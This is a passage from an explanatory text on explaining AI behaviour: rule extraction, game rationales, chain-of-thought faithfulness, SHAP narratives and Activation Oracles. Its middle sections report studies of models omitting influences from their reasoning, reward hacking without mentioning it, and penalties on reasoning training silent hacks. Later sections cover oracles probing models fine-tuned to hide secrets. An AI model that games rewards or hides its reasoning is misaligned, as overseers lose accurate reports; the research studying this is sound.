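Written out in full, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

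(B ∧ P ∧ F) ∨ (B ∧ ¬P ∧ F) ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬P ∧ F)

The first two brackets differ only in whether the robot is carrying a parcel. When the battery is low and the charger is free, the parcel makes no difference, so these brackets merge into B ∧ F. The last two differ only in the battery and merge into ¬P ∧ F. The simplified rule is

(B ∧ F) ∨ (¬P ∧ F)

A template turns this rule into "I go to the charger when the battery is low and the charger is free, or when I am not carrying a parcel and the charger is free." The program can also use the rule to explain what the robot did on a single occasion. If the robot passed a free charger while carrying a parcel and with a full battery, the program can check the rule and report that the battery was not low and the robot was carrying a parcel.

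This is much closer to a reason than a narration is, because the rule implies what the robot would have done in other situations. Anyone can test it by taking the parcel away and seeing what the robot does. Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on controllers built from hand-written conditions and on others that had learned by trial and error, including neural networks. They intended it to help non-experts find faults.

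The result depends on the list of conditions someone supplies. If the robot also avoids the charger when a person is standing next to it, and no condition covers people, the rule will sometimes be wrong and the text cannot explain why. Listing more conditions helps, but 20 conditions already give more than a million combinations.

Gaps in the observations can also cause an explanation to leave something out. Suppose nobody had seen the robot carry a parcel with a low battery while the charger was free. The shortest rule that fits the other observations is ¬P ∧ F, or "I go to the charger when I am not carrying a parcel and the charger is free." This leaves out the low-battery case, so the reader would wrongly expect the robot to keep delivering parcels until its battery ran out.

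### Rationales that imitate players

Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues avoided lists of conditions by training a network on people's explanations. Their test case was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog through traffic and across a river on floating logs. *Rationalization* (2017) set the goal of explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The first version learned from artificial sentences. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, a hand-written grammar generated these sentences to resemble players' remarks.

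For the next version, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) collected real remarks from sixty people, who played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud. Speech recognition software transcribed the explanations, and the players could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 moves with explanations. The researchers then trained an encoder-decoder network, like those in the restaurant challenge, to generate the explanation from the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left.

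The generator had two versions. The focused version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which were enough for a trained game-playing agent to play well, while the complete version received the whole board. For a move to the right, the focused version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

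In the first study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with the network's text, a random remark from the players, and a remark that three researchers had chosen as the best for that move. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each text:

1. made them confident in the character's ability to do its task;
2. looked like the work of a human;
3. adequately justified the action;
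4. helped them understand why the agent had behaved as it did.

The network's texts scored significantly higher than the random remarks on all four measures, and the researchers' choices scored higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a random remark is easy to beat, since it may describe logs when the frog is among cars. In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions of the generator directly.

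| Question | Preferred focused | Preferred complete |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had just made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

These results measure the plausibility of the network's text. They could not have measured its faithfulness to an agent's reasons, because human players made the moves in the videos. Participants nevertheless rated how well the text explained "why the agent behaved as it did".

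Accuracy had some influence on the ratings. One participant had very low confidence in texts that mentioned objects that were not there. Viewers could check claims about the board against the video, but they couldn't check whether the stated reason was the real one. For a text such as "There was a car on my left, so I moved right", a researcher could remove the car and see whether a trained agent still moved right, but the study didn't include such a test.

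The preference for the complete version is a warning for the same reason. If the researchers had attached it to an agent that received only the 7 × 7 window, its texts could have mentioned a truck at the far edge of the board that could not have affected the agent's choice. Participants liked these texts for their apparent foresight, and most wanted them from a robot that had just made a mistake, which is when an overseer most needs to know the true cause.

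Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, and they acknowledge that it need not reveal how the agent decides. They recommend adding other methods when people need a more technical explanation. Such a rationale is reasonable for a game character or a household robot whose owner wants some reassurance. But a reader who sees only the rationale has no sign that it describes what a person might have been thinking.

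### Giving a language model a decision tree

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the fluency of a learned explainer while tying its text to the agent's behaviour. Their method needs only a record of the situations the agent met and what it did in each. A program fits a decision tree to this record. The tree is a series of simple questions, each depending on the previous answer, that ends in a predicted action. To explain what the agent did in a given situation, the program finds that situation's path through the tree and includes it in the instructions to a language model.

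For the delivery robot, the path might be "charger free: yes; battery low: yes; action: go to charger". The language model could then write, "It went to the charger because its battery was low and the charger was free." The user can also ask follow-up questions, which a fixed template handles badly.

The researchers counted hallucinations in 30 explanations, ten for each of three agents. One agent played optimally, one played less well, and one went north whatever its situation. The third agent is a good test because the correct explanation is so unusual, and a language model that tends to explain actions by goals could easily make up a purpose for going north.

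They compared the method with two alternatives: giving the language model five randomly chosen examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the path, and giving it no information about the agent's behaviour. The decision path led to significantly fewer hallucinations than either. Surprisingly, explanations based on five examples contained more factual errors than those written without any information about behaviour. Perhaps the model generalised too readily from so few cases. No more than five examples fitted into the language model's input at the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models, which could read thousands.

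*Understanding Your Agent* (2023), a longer account of the method, adds two studies with participants and concludes that the explanations are plausible and useful. The April 2025 version, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, reports that the explanations helped both people and language models understand the agent's behaviour. One measure was how well readers could predict the agent's actions. This is a better test than a rating because the accuracy of a prediction doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of the text.

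But the same version reports that both actual hallucinations and those participants thought they saw generally had no correlation with prediction accuracy or helpfulness ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers may not have found the false details important, which fits what some said in interviews, or may not have noticed them. Neither explanation would reassure an overseer, because if invented details don't lower ratings, a developer who uses ratings to improve an explainer has no pressure to remove them.

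Counting hallucinations also tests only whether the text matches the path through the tree, and the tree only approximates the agent. The tree can predict the wrong action, which is easy to detect, or the right action for the wrong reason. Suppose the delivery robot responds to its battery level, but the tree splits on the hours since its last charge because the two are usually correlated. The explanation "It went to the charger because it had been working for six hours" would match the path exactly, but it would mislead an engineer whose robot had an ageing battery that ran down in three hours.

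The tree also limits the method to agents with inputs such as "this room contains rubble". It does not work on dense inputs such as camera images, where a single pixel means little. The 2025 version suggests extracting recognisable concepts from such inputs first, or using more complex trees. Either change would make the link between tree and agent harder to check.

### What a model writes while it works

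Many software agents are now language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This seems to supply the missing reason, since the overseer can read the agent's own working. Unlike a Frogger rationale, a chain of thought can also affect what the agent does next, because the model takes it as input as it continues.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews one way to test whether a model relied on its written reasoning in a given case. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they insert a serious mistake, the model was probably not relying on that part of the text.

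Another test looks for omissions. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint very likely influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

mention rate = switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

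For example, if a model switches its answer on 60 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 15 of those cases, its rate is 25%. The other 140 questions do not count. This test is one of the few that check an explanation by changing a possible cause and observing the effect.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model on tasks whose flawed scoring let it earn a high score by choosing a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. Still, the models left out influences on their answers even though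 no one had penalised them for mentioning those influences.

How much it matters that a model's reasoning omits a hint depends on what the reader needs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The rest of the text may still describe steps the model relied on. But a teacher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or copied a leaked answer key needs to know about the hint, so for her the omission is serious even if each step in the text is true.

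*Lie to Me* describes a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. According to the work it reviews, monitorability varies sharply between model families.

### How a penalty can train omission

Developers may want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals bad behaviour, as it sometimes does. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it when a program passes a set of tests. The model can solve the problem properly, or it can write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking.

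Suppose a passed test earns 1 point, the shortcut always passes, and a proper attempt passes 40% of the time. The company deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. With the invented shares below, the average reward at the start of training is about 0.35.

| Attempt | Share at the start | Average reward | Difference from the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | 50% | 0.4 | +0.05 |
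| Shortcut, mentioned | 44% | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 6% | 1.0 | +0.65 |

Reinforcement learning, the method behind this kind of training, makes attempts more likely if they earn more than average and less likely if they earn less. The penalty discourages shortcuts that the model mentions, but it gives proper solutions only a small advantage and unmentioned shortcuts a far larger one. The model therefore increasingly takes shortcuts without mentioning them. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because some early attempts happened to take shortcuts without mentioning them and training reinforced those attempts.

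Without the penalty, a shortcut would earn 1 point whether or not the model wrote about it, so the reward would not favour silence. The model would still learn to take shortcuts, but the overseer could read about more of them. The penalty could work as intended if the model could not find the shortcut without writing it down, because then there would be no silent attempts to reinforce.

Google found this pattern in one of its own training runs, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

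- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had probably grown. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start became roughly 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the suspicious words, so a simple search for those words would have been especially misleading.

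The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the decline, rather than training in general. Reasoning can be incomplete even without the penalty, since about one hack in nine went unmentioned at the start.

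Cheng also points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. This skill would presumably make it easier for training to remove a topic from that reasoning without changing the behaviour.

The same incentive can arise with any report that affects a reward. Suppose the company in the server example trains its agent on overseers' approvals, and the overseers reject every run whose report mentions a deleted backup. They will approve runs that end with report C, which leaves the deletion out, and training will produce more of them. A penalty based on the log would not have this effect, because the log lists the deletion whether or not the report does.

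## Putting feature attributions into sentences

For many models simpler than agents, such as those that score loan applications, researchers can compute something close to the reasons that an agent's log leaves out. A feature attribution gives each of the model's inputs, or features, a signed number for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. Few applicants can interpret these numbers, so developers increasingly have a language model turn them into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that these texts are often people's main resource for understanding and contesting a decision against them.

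### One loan, four numbers

The most widely used attribution method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A program adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. Until it adds a feature, it fills the gap with values from other applicants. The change can depend on which features are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Feature i receives

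φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and f(S) is the prediction when the program has added only the features in S. The fraction containing factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a bank's model predicts a 35% risk of default on average and a 70% risk for one applicant. Her long loan alone adds 20 percentage points and her low account balance alone adds 10, but together they add 40. If the features are added one at a time, the loan length comes before the balance in half of all possible orders and adds 20 points. In the other half it comes after and adds 30, so its attribution is the average, 25. The balance's attribution is 15, the average of 10 and 20. The other two features have the same effect in any order.

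| Feature | Value | SHAP value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | +25 |
| Account balance | under €200 | +15 |
| Credit history | all earlier loans repaid | −10 |
| Time in current job | under a year | +5 |
| Total | | +35 |

SHAP values always add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as one of three conditions that together allow only one set of values. But those values still depend on how the program handles features it has not yet added, which the conditions don't specify.

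The numbers are also easy to misread as advice. If the applicant chose a loan of typical length, her risk would fall by 30 points rather than 25, because the extra risk from combining a long loan with a low balance would disappear too.

### A template sentence and a narrative

A template could report the attribution like this:

"The model estimates a 70% risk of default, compared with 35% on average. Loan length (48 months) added 25 points, account balance (under €200) added 15 and time in current job (under a year) added 5. Credit history (all earlier loans repaid) subtracted 10."

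A language model might write:

"We declined your application mainly because you asked to repay over 48 months. A lot can change in four years, and your low account balance suggests you would have little to fall back on. Your excellent repayment record counted in your favour, but it was not enough."

The narrative drops the applicant's short time in her job and the size of every contribution. It also adds two reasons that are not in the table: that circumstances change over four years, and that she has no other savings. The model may have learned only that long loans in the bank's records often went unpaid. The applicant can't tell which parts of the explanation came from the attribution and which came from the language model.

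Developers often ask models to add reasons why features might have mattered. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, told their models to suggest such a reason for each feature. This leads to claims such as that a football team's fouls hurt its chances of an award because people dislike aggressive play. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat cause-and-effect links as part of what separates a narrative from a plain description. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that narratives can confuse attribution with causal inference.

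Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score the added reasons by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 reasons to sound less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But perplexity gave inconsistent results on complete narratives written from falsified tables. Even a reliable version would measure only plausibility, and a plausible reason may still have nothing to do with the prediction being explained.

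### Agreement on sign, rank and value

The rest of a narrative is easier to check. In the method of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, a second language model reads the text and lists each feature it mentions, with its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value, if the text gives one. A program then compares this list with the table:

agreement = extracted entries that match the table ÷ all extracted entries

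It scores rank, sign and value separately. The loan narrative above scores 1 on all three, because the three features it mentions are in the right order and have the right signs, and the value of 48 months is correct. Leaving out the applicant's job doesn't lower its scores. If the narrative had swapped the loan length and the balance, two of its three ranks would have been wrong, and it would have scored 1/3 for rank.

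The table shows first-draft scores, with the lowest and highest of four runs for the 2024 study. The 2026 figures come from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026).

| Writer | Study | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the research team) | 2024 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
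| GPT-5 | 2026 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2026 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The newer models were not clearly better, though the comparison is rough because the later study used more datasets, had each model check its own narratives, and counted a missing value as correct.

Many narratives can contain a mistake even when agreement per feature is high. He and Martens found at least one error in 31 of 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four features. They then had a checker report the errors and a language model rewrite the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, three narratives still had reported errors at the end. When they added a critic that asked for better flow, 25 to 28 narratives still had reported errors. The critic would suggest, for example, putting all the favourable factors together, so the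 factors were no longer in order of importance.

The checker itself made some of the remaining errors. If a text calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", it is unclear which is larger. A template that prints the numbers avoids this problem.

### Corrections that hide a strange model

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also gave the models falsified tables, with the order of importance reversed and every sign flipped. One such table might imply that scoring goals hurt a team's chances of winning the man-of-the-match award. A faithful narrative would report the flipped signs, so almost none of its signs should match the original table. Between 15% and 31% matched, depending on the model. The language models had apparently changed implausible claims, most often a claim that failing past classes helped a student pass.

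This also happened with a genuine attribution in one of He and Martens's cases. A lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. Such a change hides the strange detail that an overseer may most need to see, as the corrected battle date did in the study of counterfactual facts.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a worse failure in a credit-scoring system. An applicant asked to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the model put the risk of default at 94%. The loan amount was by far the largest factor, but the narrative omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. This is a single case from phi-2, a very small language model, so it gives no error rate. Pratama and Tseng recommend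 automatically checking whether each narrative gets the features, their directions and the main factor right, and sending a template text if any check fails.

Some groups of applicants may get more of these errors than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Certain feature values prompted plausible but false statements, and some social groups had those values more often, so the narratives written for them were less faithful. Using a more faithful language model removed this gap. When the researchers told the language models about attributes such as sex or race, which the scoring model had not used, some groups also received less explanation or a more negative one.

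### Style and omissions

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and used a formula to score conciseness. To be complete, a narrative had to give every feature with its value and direction, so omissions lowered its score. Fluency meant matching the style of sample narratives that a user had supplied.

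| Samples in the writer's instructions | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Five written by people | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| One by a person, three generated | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

All scores are out of 4. The human samples made the texts shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate and less complete. The generated samples reduced accuracy and completeness less, perhaps because the system kept only those that the grader had marked as fully accurate and complete.

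Part of the fall in accuracy came from one set of narratives about computer files, which scored zero. The human samples for this set used phrases such as "the large metadata size". Zytek and colleagues suspect that the grader marked these phrases wrong because it had no figures for a typical file. But the writer had no such figures either, so "large" was a guess, much like the fixtures that basketball generators learned to invent. The grader also rejected a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom. The grader had matched human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives, but the researchers had used those same 50 to adjust its instructions.

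Completeness in this sense covers only the features that the writer receives, and developers usually pass on only the most important ones. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the top four features carried 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so more than a quarter was left out before the language model wrote anything. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a related score, SHAP-mass coverage, of 0.942 for its narratives. If coverage is the mentioned features' share of the total absolute attribution, the loan narrative scores 50/55, or 0.91.

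Even a complete list can leave out what an applicant needs to know. Pratama and Tseng's model gave previous defaults almost no weight because the lender's loan grade already reflected them. A narrative could therefore describe the model correctly without mentioning the defaults that had lowered the grade.

### Convincing stories and correct answers

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about narratives that GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values. Members of the public found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%. Only the data scientists were given the SHAP values, so the public could not check whether a narrative matched them. One example narrative in the paper describes a rejected applicant as living in "their own house", although the table beside it lists the housing as rented.

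A separate survey did test understanding. Sixty-eight people answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot, with different cases each time.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that fits the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
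| Decide on the loan (counted as correct if it matched the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The stories may have had an advantage on the summary question, since matching one text to another is easier than putting a chart into words. The second question is better evidence of understanding, because readers had to work out something about the model's behaviour. The last question does not measure whether decisions were good, because the model could have been wrong.

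More recent work gives less reason to expect better decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding generated text to seven kinds of explanatory chart raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale, but these were readers' own ratings. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, SHAP values and model's error figures, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so people might have done better or worse.

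*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment with human participants, using narratives that were not based on SHAP. The narratives did not meaningfully improve decisions compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, regardless of how persuasive they were.

### A faithful report of a wrong attribution

Agreement scores measure how well a report matches the feature attribution. They don't test whether the attribution accurately describes the model, so a report can score well even when the attribution is wrong.

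SHAP has a documented weakness in how it fills in missing features. It mixes one applicant's values with another's, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Pratama and Tseng note that an adversary can exploit these inputs to fool SHAP. Suppose a lender's program rejects real applicants for being foreign workers but detects the artificial mixtures and scores those by loan length alone. For a foreign worker who wants a long loan, SHAP would then attribute the rejection mostly to the loan length. A narrative that repeated this would score 1 for rank, sign and value without telling the applicant that she was rejected for being a foreign worker.

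Attributions can also be wrong without an adversary. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features extracted from a language model's activations. The researchers changed each feature and compared the effect with its SHAP value. The sizes of the effects and the SHAP values were weakly correlated, at 0.26 to 0.28 depending on the setup, and their directions showed no significant correlation. Even if a narrative had copied every SHAP sign correctly, its reader would have learned little about which way those features pushed the model.

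## Models trained to answer questions about activations

The numbers in an activation, unlike the features in an attribution, have no names that a reader can look up, and each probe measures only one property. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. It is a kind of verbalizer, and the user's question determines what the report covers.

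### From an activation to an answer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target, the model under study. The copy receives a prompt with a layer number, some placeholders and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, a program adds one of the target's activations to the oracle's own list of numbers at an early layer, so the oracle processes the activation as if it were a word in the question:

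h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's list of numbers at the placeholder, v is the target's activation, and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers). Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The program shrinks v to length 5, which gives (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The rescaling keeps the direction of v but not its size, so activations from different layers are all added at a size the oracle can handle.

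Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby words | 600,000 | The words before or after the activation | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
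| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | An answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instructions the target had received |

In every case, the researchers relied on the text that had produced the activation to know the answer, since nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes this as the main limitation of such methods. The training covers only a narrow range of questions, and the oracle has to generalise to the ones an overseer cares about.

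### Finding what fine-tuning added

Karvonen and colleagues tested this generalisation on models fine-tuned (trained further) to have a secret or a bad habit. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. In the secret-word test, for example, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it. The researchers told the model to state the word, and it gave a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle the model's activations and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

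| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals |
| State a coded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using the model's internals |
| Find out what a model fine-tuned on harmful advice had learned | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier method |
| State facts about fictional people, given only a name | about 14% | about 5% for the same model without oracle training |

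The oracle also beat the earlier methods at finding the user's gender when a model had learned it but denied knowing it. It needed only one question per test, while earlier methods used tuned procedures of up to four steps. But Anthropic notes in a summary of the research that prompting the model in the right way worked better than the oracle on the coded instructions.

A report scored 2 out of 5 for harmful advice if it identified the topic of the fine-tuning, such as finance, without mentioning that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because most of the models behaved normally outside that topic. But the omission is serious because an overseer would want to know that the advice was bad, so the score is less useful to an overseer than it may look.

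The oracle's results also depend on which activations it receives. An oracle trained only on the hidden-instruction data named 4.4% of the secret words when given the activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given a single well-chosen activation. The researchers could compare these choices because they knew the secret words, but an overseer auditing a real model would have no such answers to check against.

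### Text inversion

Suppose the server agent has just written "the old backup can go". An overseer takes an activation from that point and asks the oracle what the agent will do next, and the oracle answers that the agent will delete a backup. The oracle may have decoded the agent's plan from the activation. But the activation also carries traces of the words the agent has just written, and most of the oracle's training consisted of recovering such words. It may instead have recovered the sentence and inferred the deletion from it, which researchers call text inversion. The answer is true either way, but the overseer could have made the same inference from the log.

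The oracle is a capable language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge or draw a conclusion that the target never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues itself and report the conclusion as the target's belief.

One control is to remove the activation. If a model that sees only the text answers just as well, the test doesn't require reading activations. If an oracle does well with neither the text nor the activation, its answers come from its own knowledge. Another control is to ask questions that the text can't answer, such as those about facts researchers added to the target model by fine-tuning.

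Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used both controls on two forerunners of the Activation Oracle. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without any special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the model on the hidden-instruction questions. The researchers first ran a standard test in which the explainer completes facts such as the currency of the United States.

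| Explainer | What it receives | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | All activations in one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary model | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model's accuracy also averaged 0.64. Text inversion would therefore be enough to explain LIT's score, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

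For the other control, they fine-tuned target models on three versions of invented biographies and gave the explainer activations from prompts about these people. In the first version, people had the nationalities and tastes that their names suggest, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In the second, the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. In the third, the names and facts were wholly invented, and accuracy was zero for every attribute. For targets trained on the shuffled facts, the explainer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. So if a target had learned that Ahmed Hassan was Italian, the explainer would have been more likely to call him Egyptian than Italian.

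Li and colleagues also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the explainer but not to the target. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since their dataset for training explainers had at most ten possible values per attribute, but the explainer was clearly attributing facts to the target that only the explainer had learned.

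Oracles may still be able to read activations despite these results. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and explainers trained much more narrowly than Karvonen's. On a recreated version of the shuffled biographies, Karvonen's oracles averaged about 14%, and one built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing. The secret-word test is better evidence for the oracles. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so they couldn't have named it 21% of the time by text inversion alone.

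### Questions an overseer might ask

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the published oracles for the Qwen3 models. The oracles scored at or near chance on the three tasks that ruled out text inversion.

| Question | Why nearby text doesn't help | What the oracle did |
|---|---|---|
| What answer will the model give to this arithmetic problem? | The model has not yet written any of it | Gave the same few numbers whatever the problem |
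| Did the model change its answer to suit the user? | Its reasoning never mentions the user | Could not reliably distinguish these cases from ordinary ones |
| What is the model confused about in this puzzle? | The puzzle leaves out a key fact | Could not identify the problem |

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack, or abandon its current line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the reasoning to change the cause, the results suggested that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the point where the activation was taken.

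The paper also includes questions about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle answered these mostly from its own knowledge. An oracle made from a Qwen model has learned much the same facts as the Qwen model it examines, so it could describe a censored event correctly even if the target's activations didn't represent that event. The paper recommends that every future evaluation include a run without activations.

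The oracles did better on narrower tasks. They could choose the reason for backtracking from several plausible options, and they could predict neighbouring words, a task that resembles their training. They could also detect that someone had slightly altered the target's activations to push it towards a theme. This could be useful because they detected the change before it showed in the target's writing.

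### Vague answers as omissions

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in its tests were too generic to check. For example, suppose a model has just written a total of 4,006 and is about to check whether it dropped a minus sign. An oracle might report, "The model is unsure about its calculation." This is true, but it would also be true most times a model stops to check its work.

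Such a sentence has perfect precision but zero recall if the overseer needed to know about the minus sign. It is "too weak" in van Deemter's scheme, like a restaurant description that leaves out the price. But it can be harder to notice than an ordinary omission, because the overseer may think it answers her question. Penalizing only false claims would encourage such answers, just as it would encourage shorter basketball reports.

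### Better training data and AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept much of this criticism but think some of the tests underrated the oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in sycophantic cases than in ordinary ones, even when "No" remained more likely. Given a random case of each kind, it gave the sycophantic one the higher probability of "Yes" 83% of the time (this measure is called AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. So the oracle had picked up a signal, but an overseer who read only its answers would have missed it because they were all "No".

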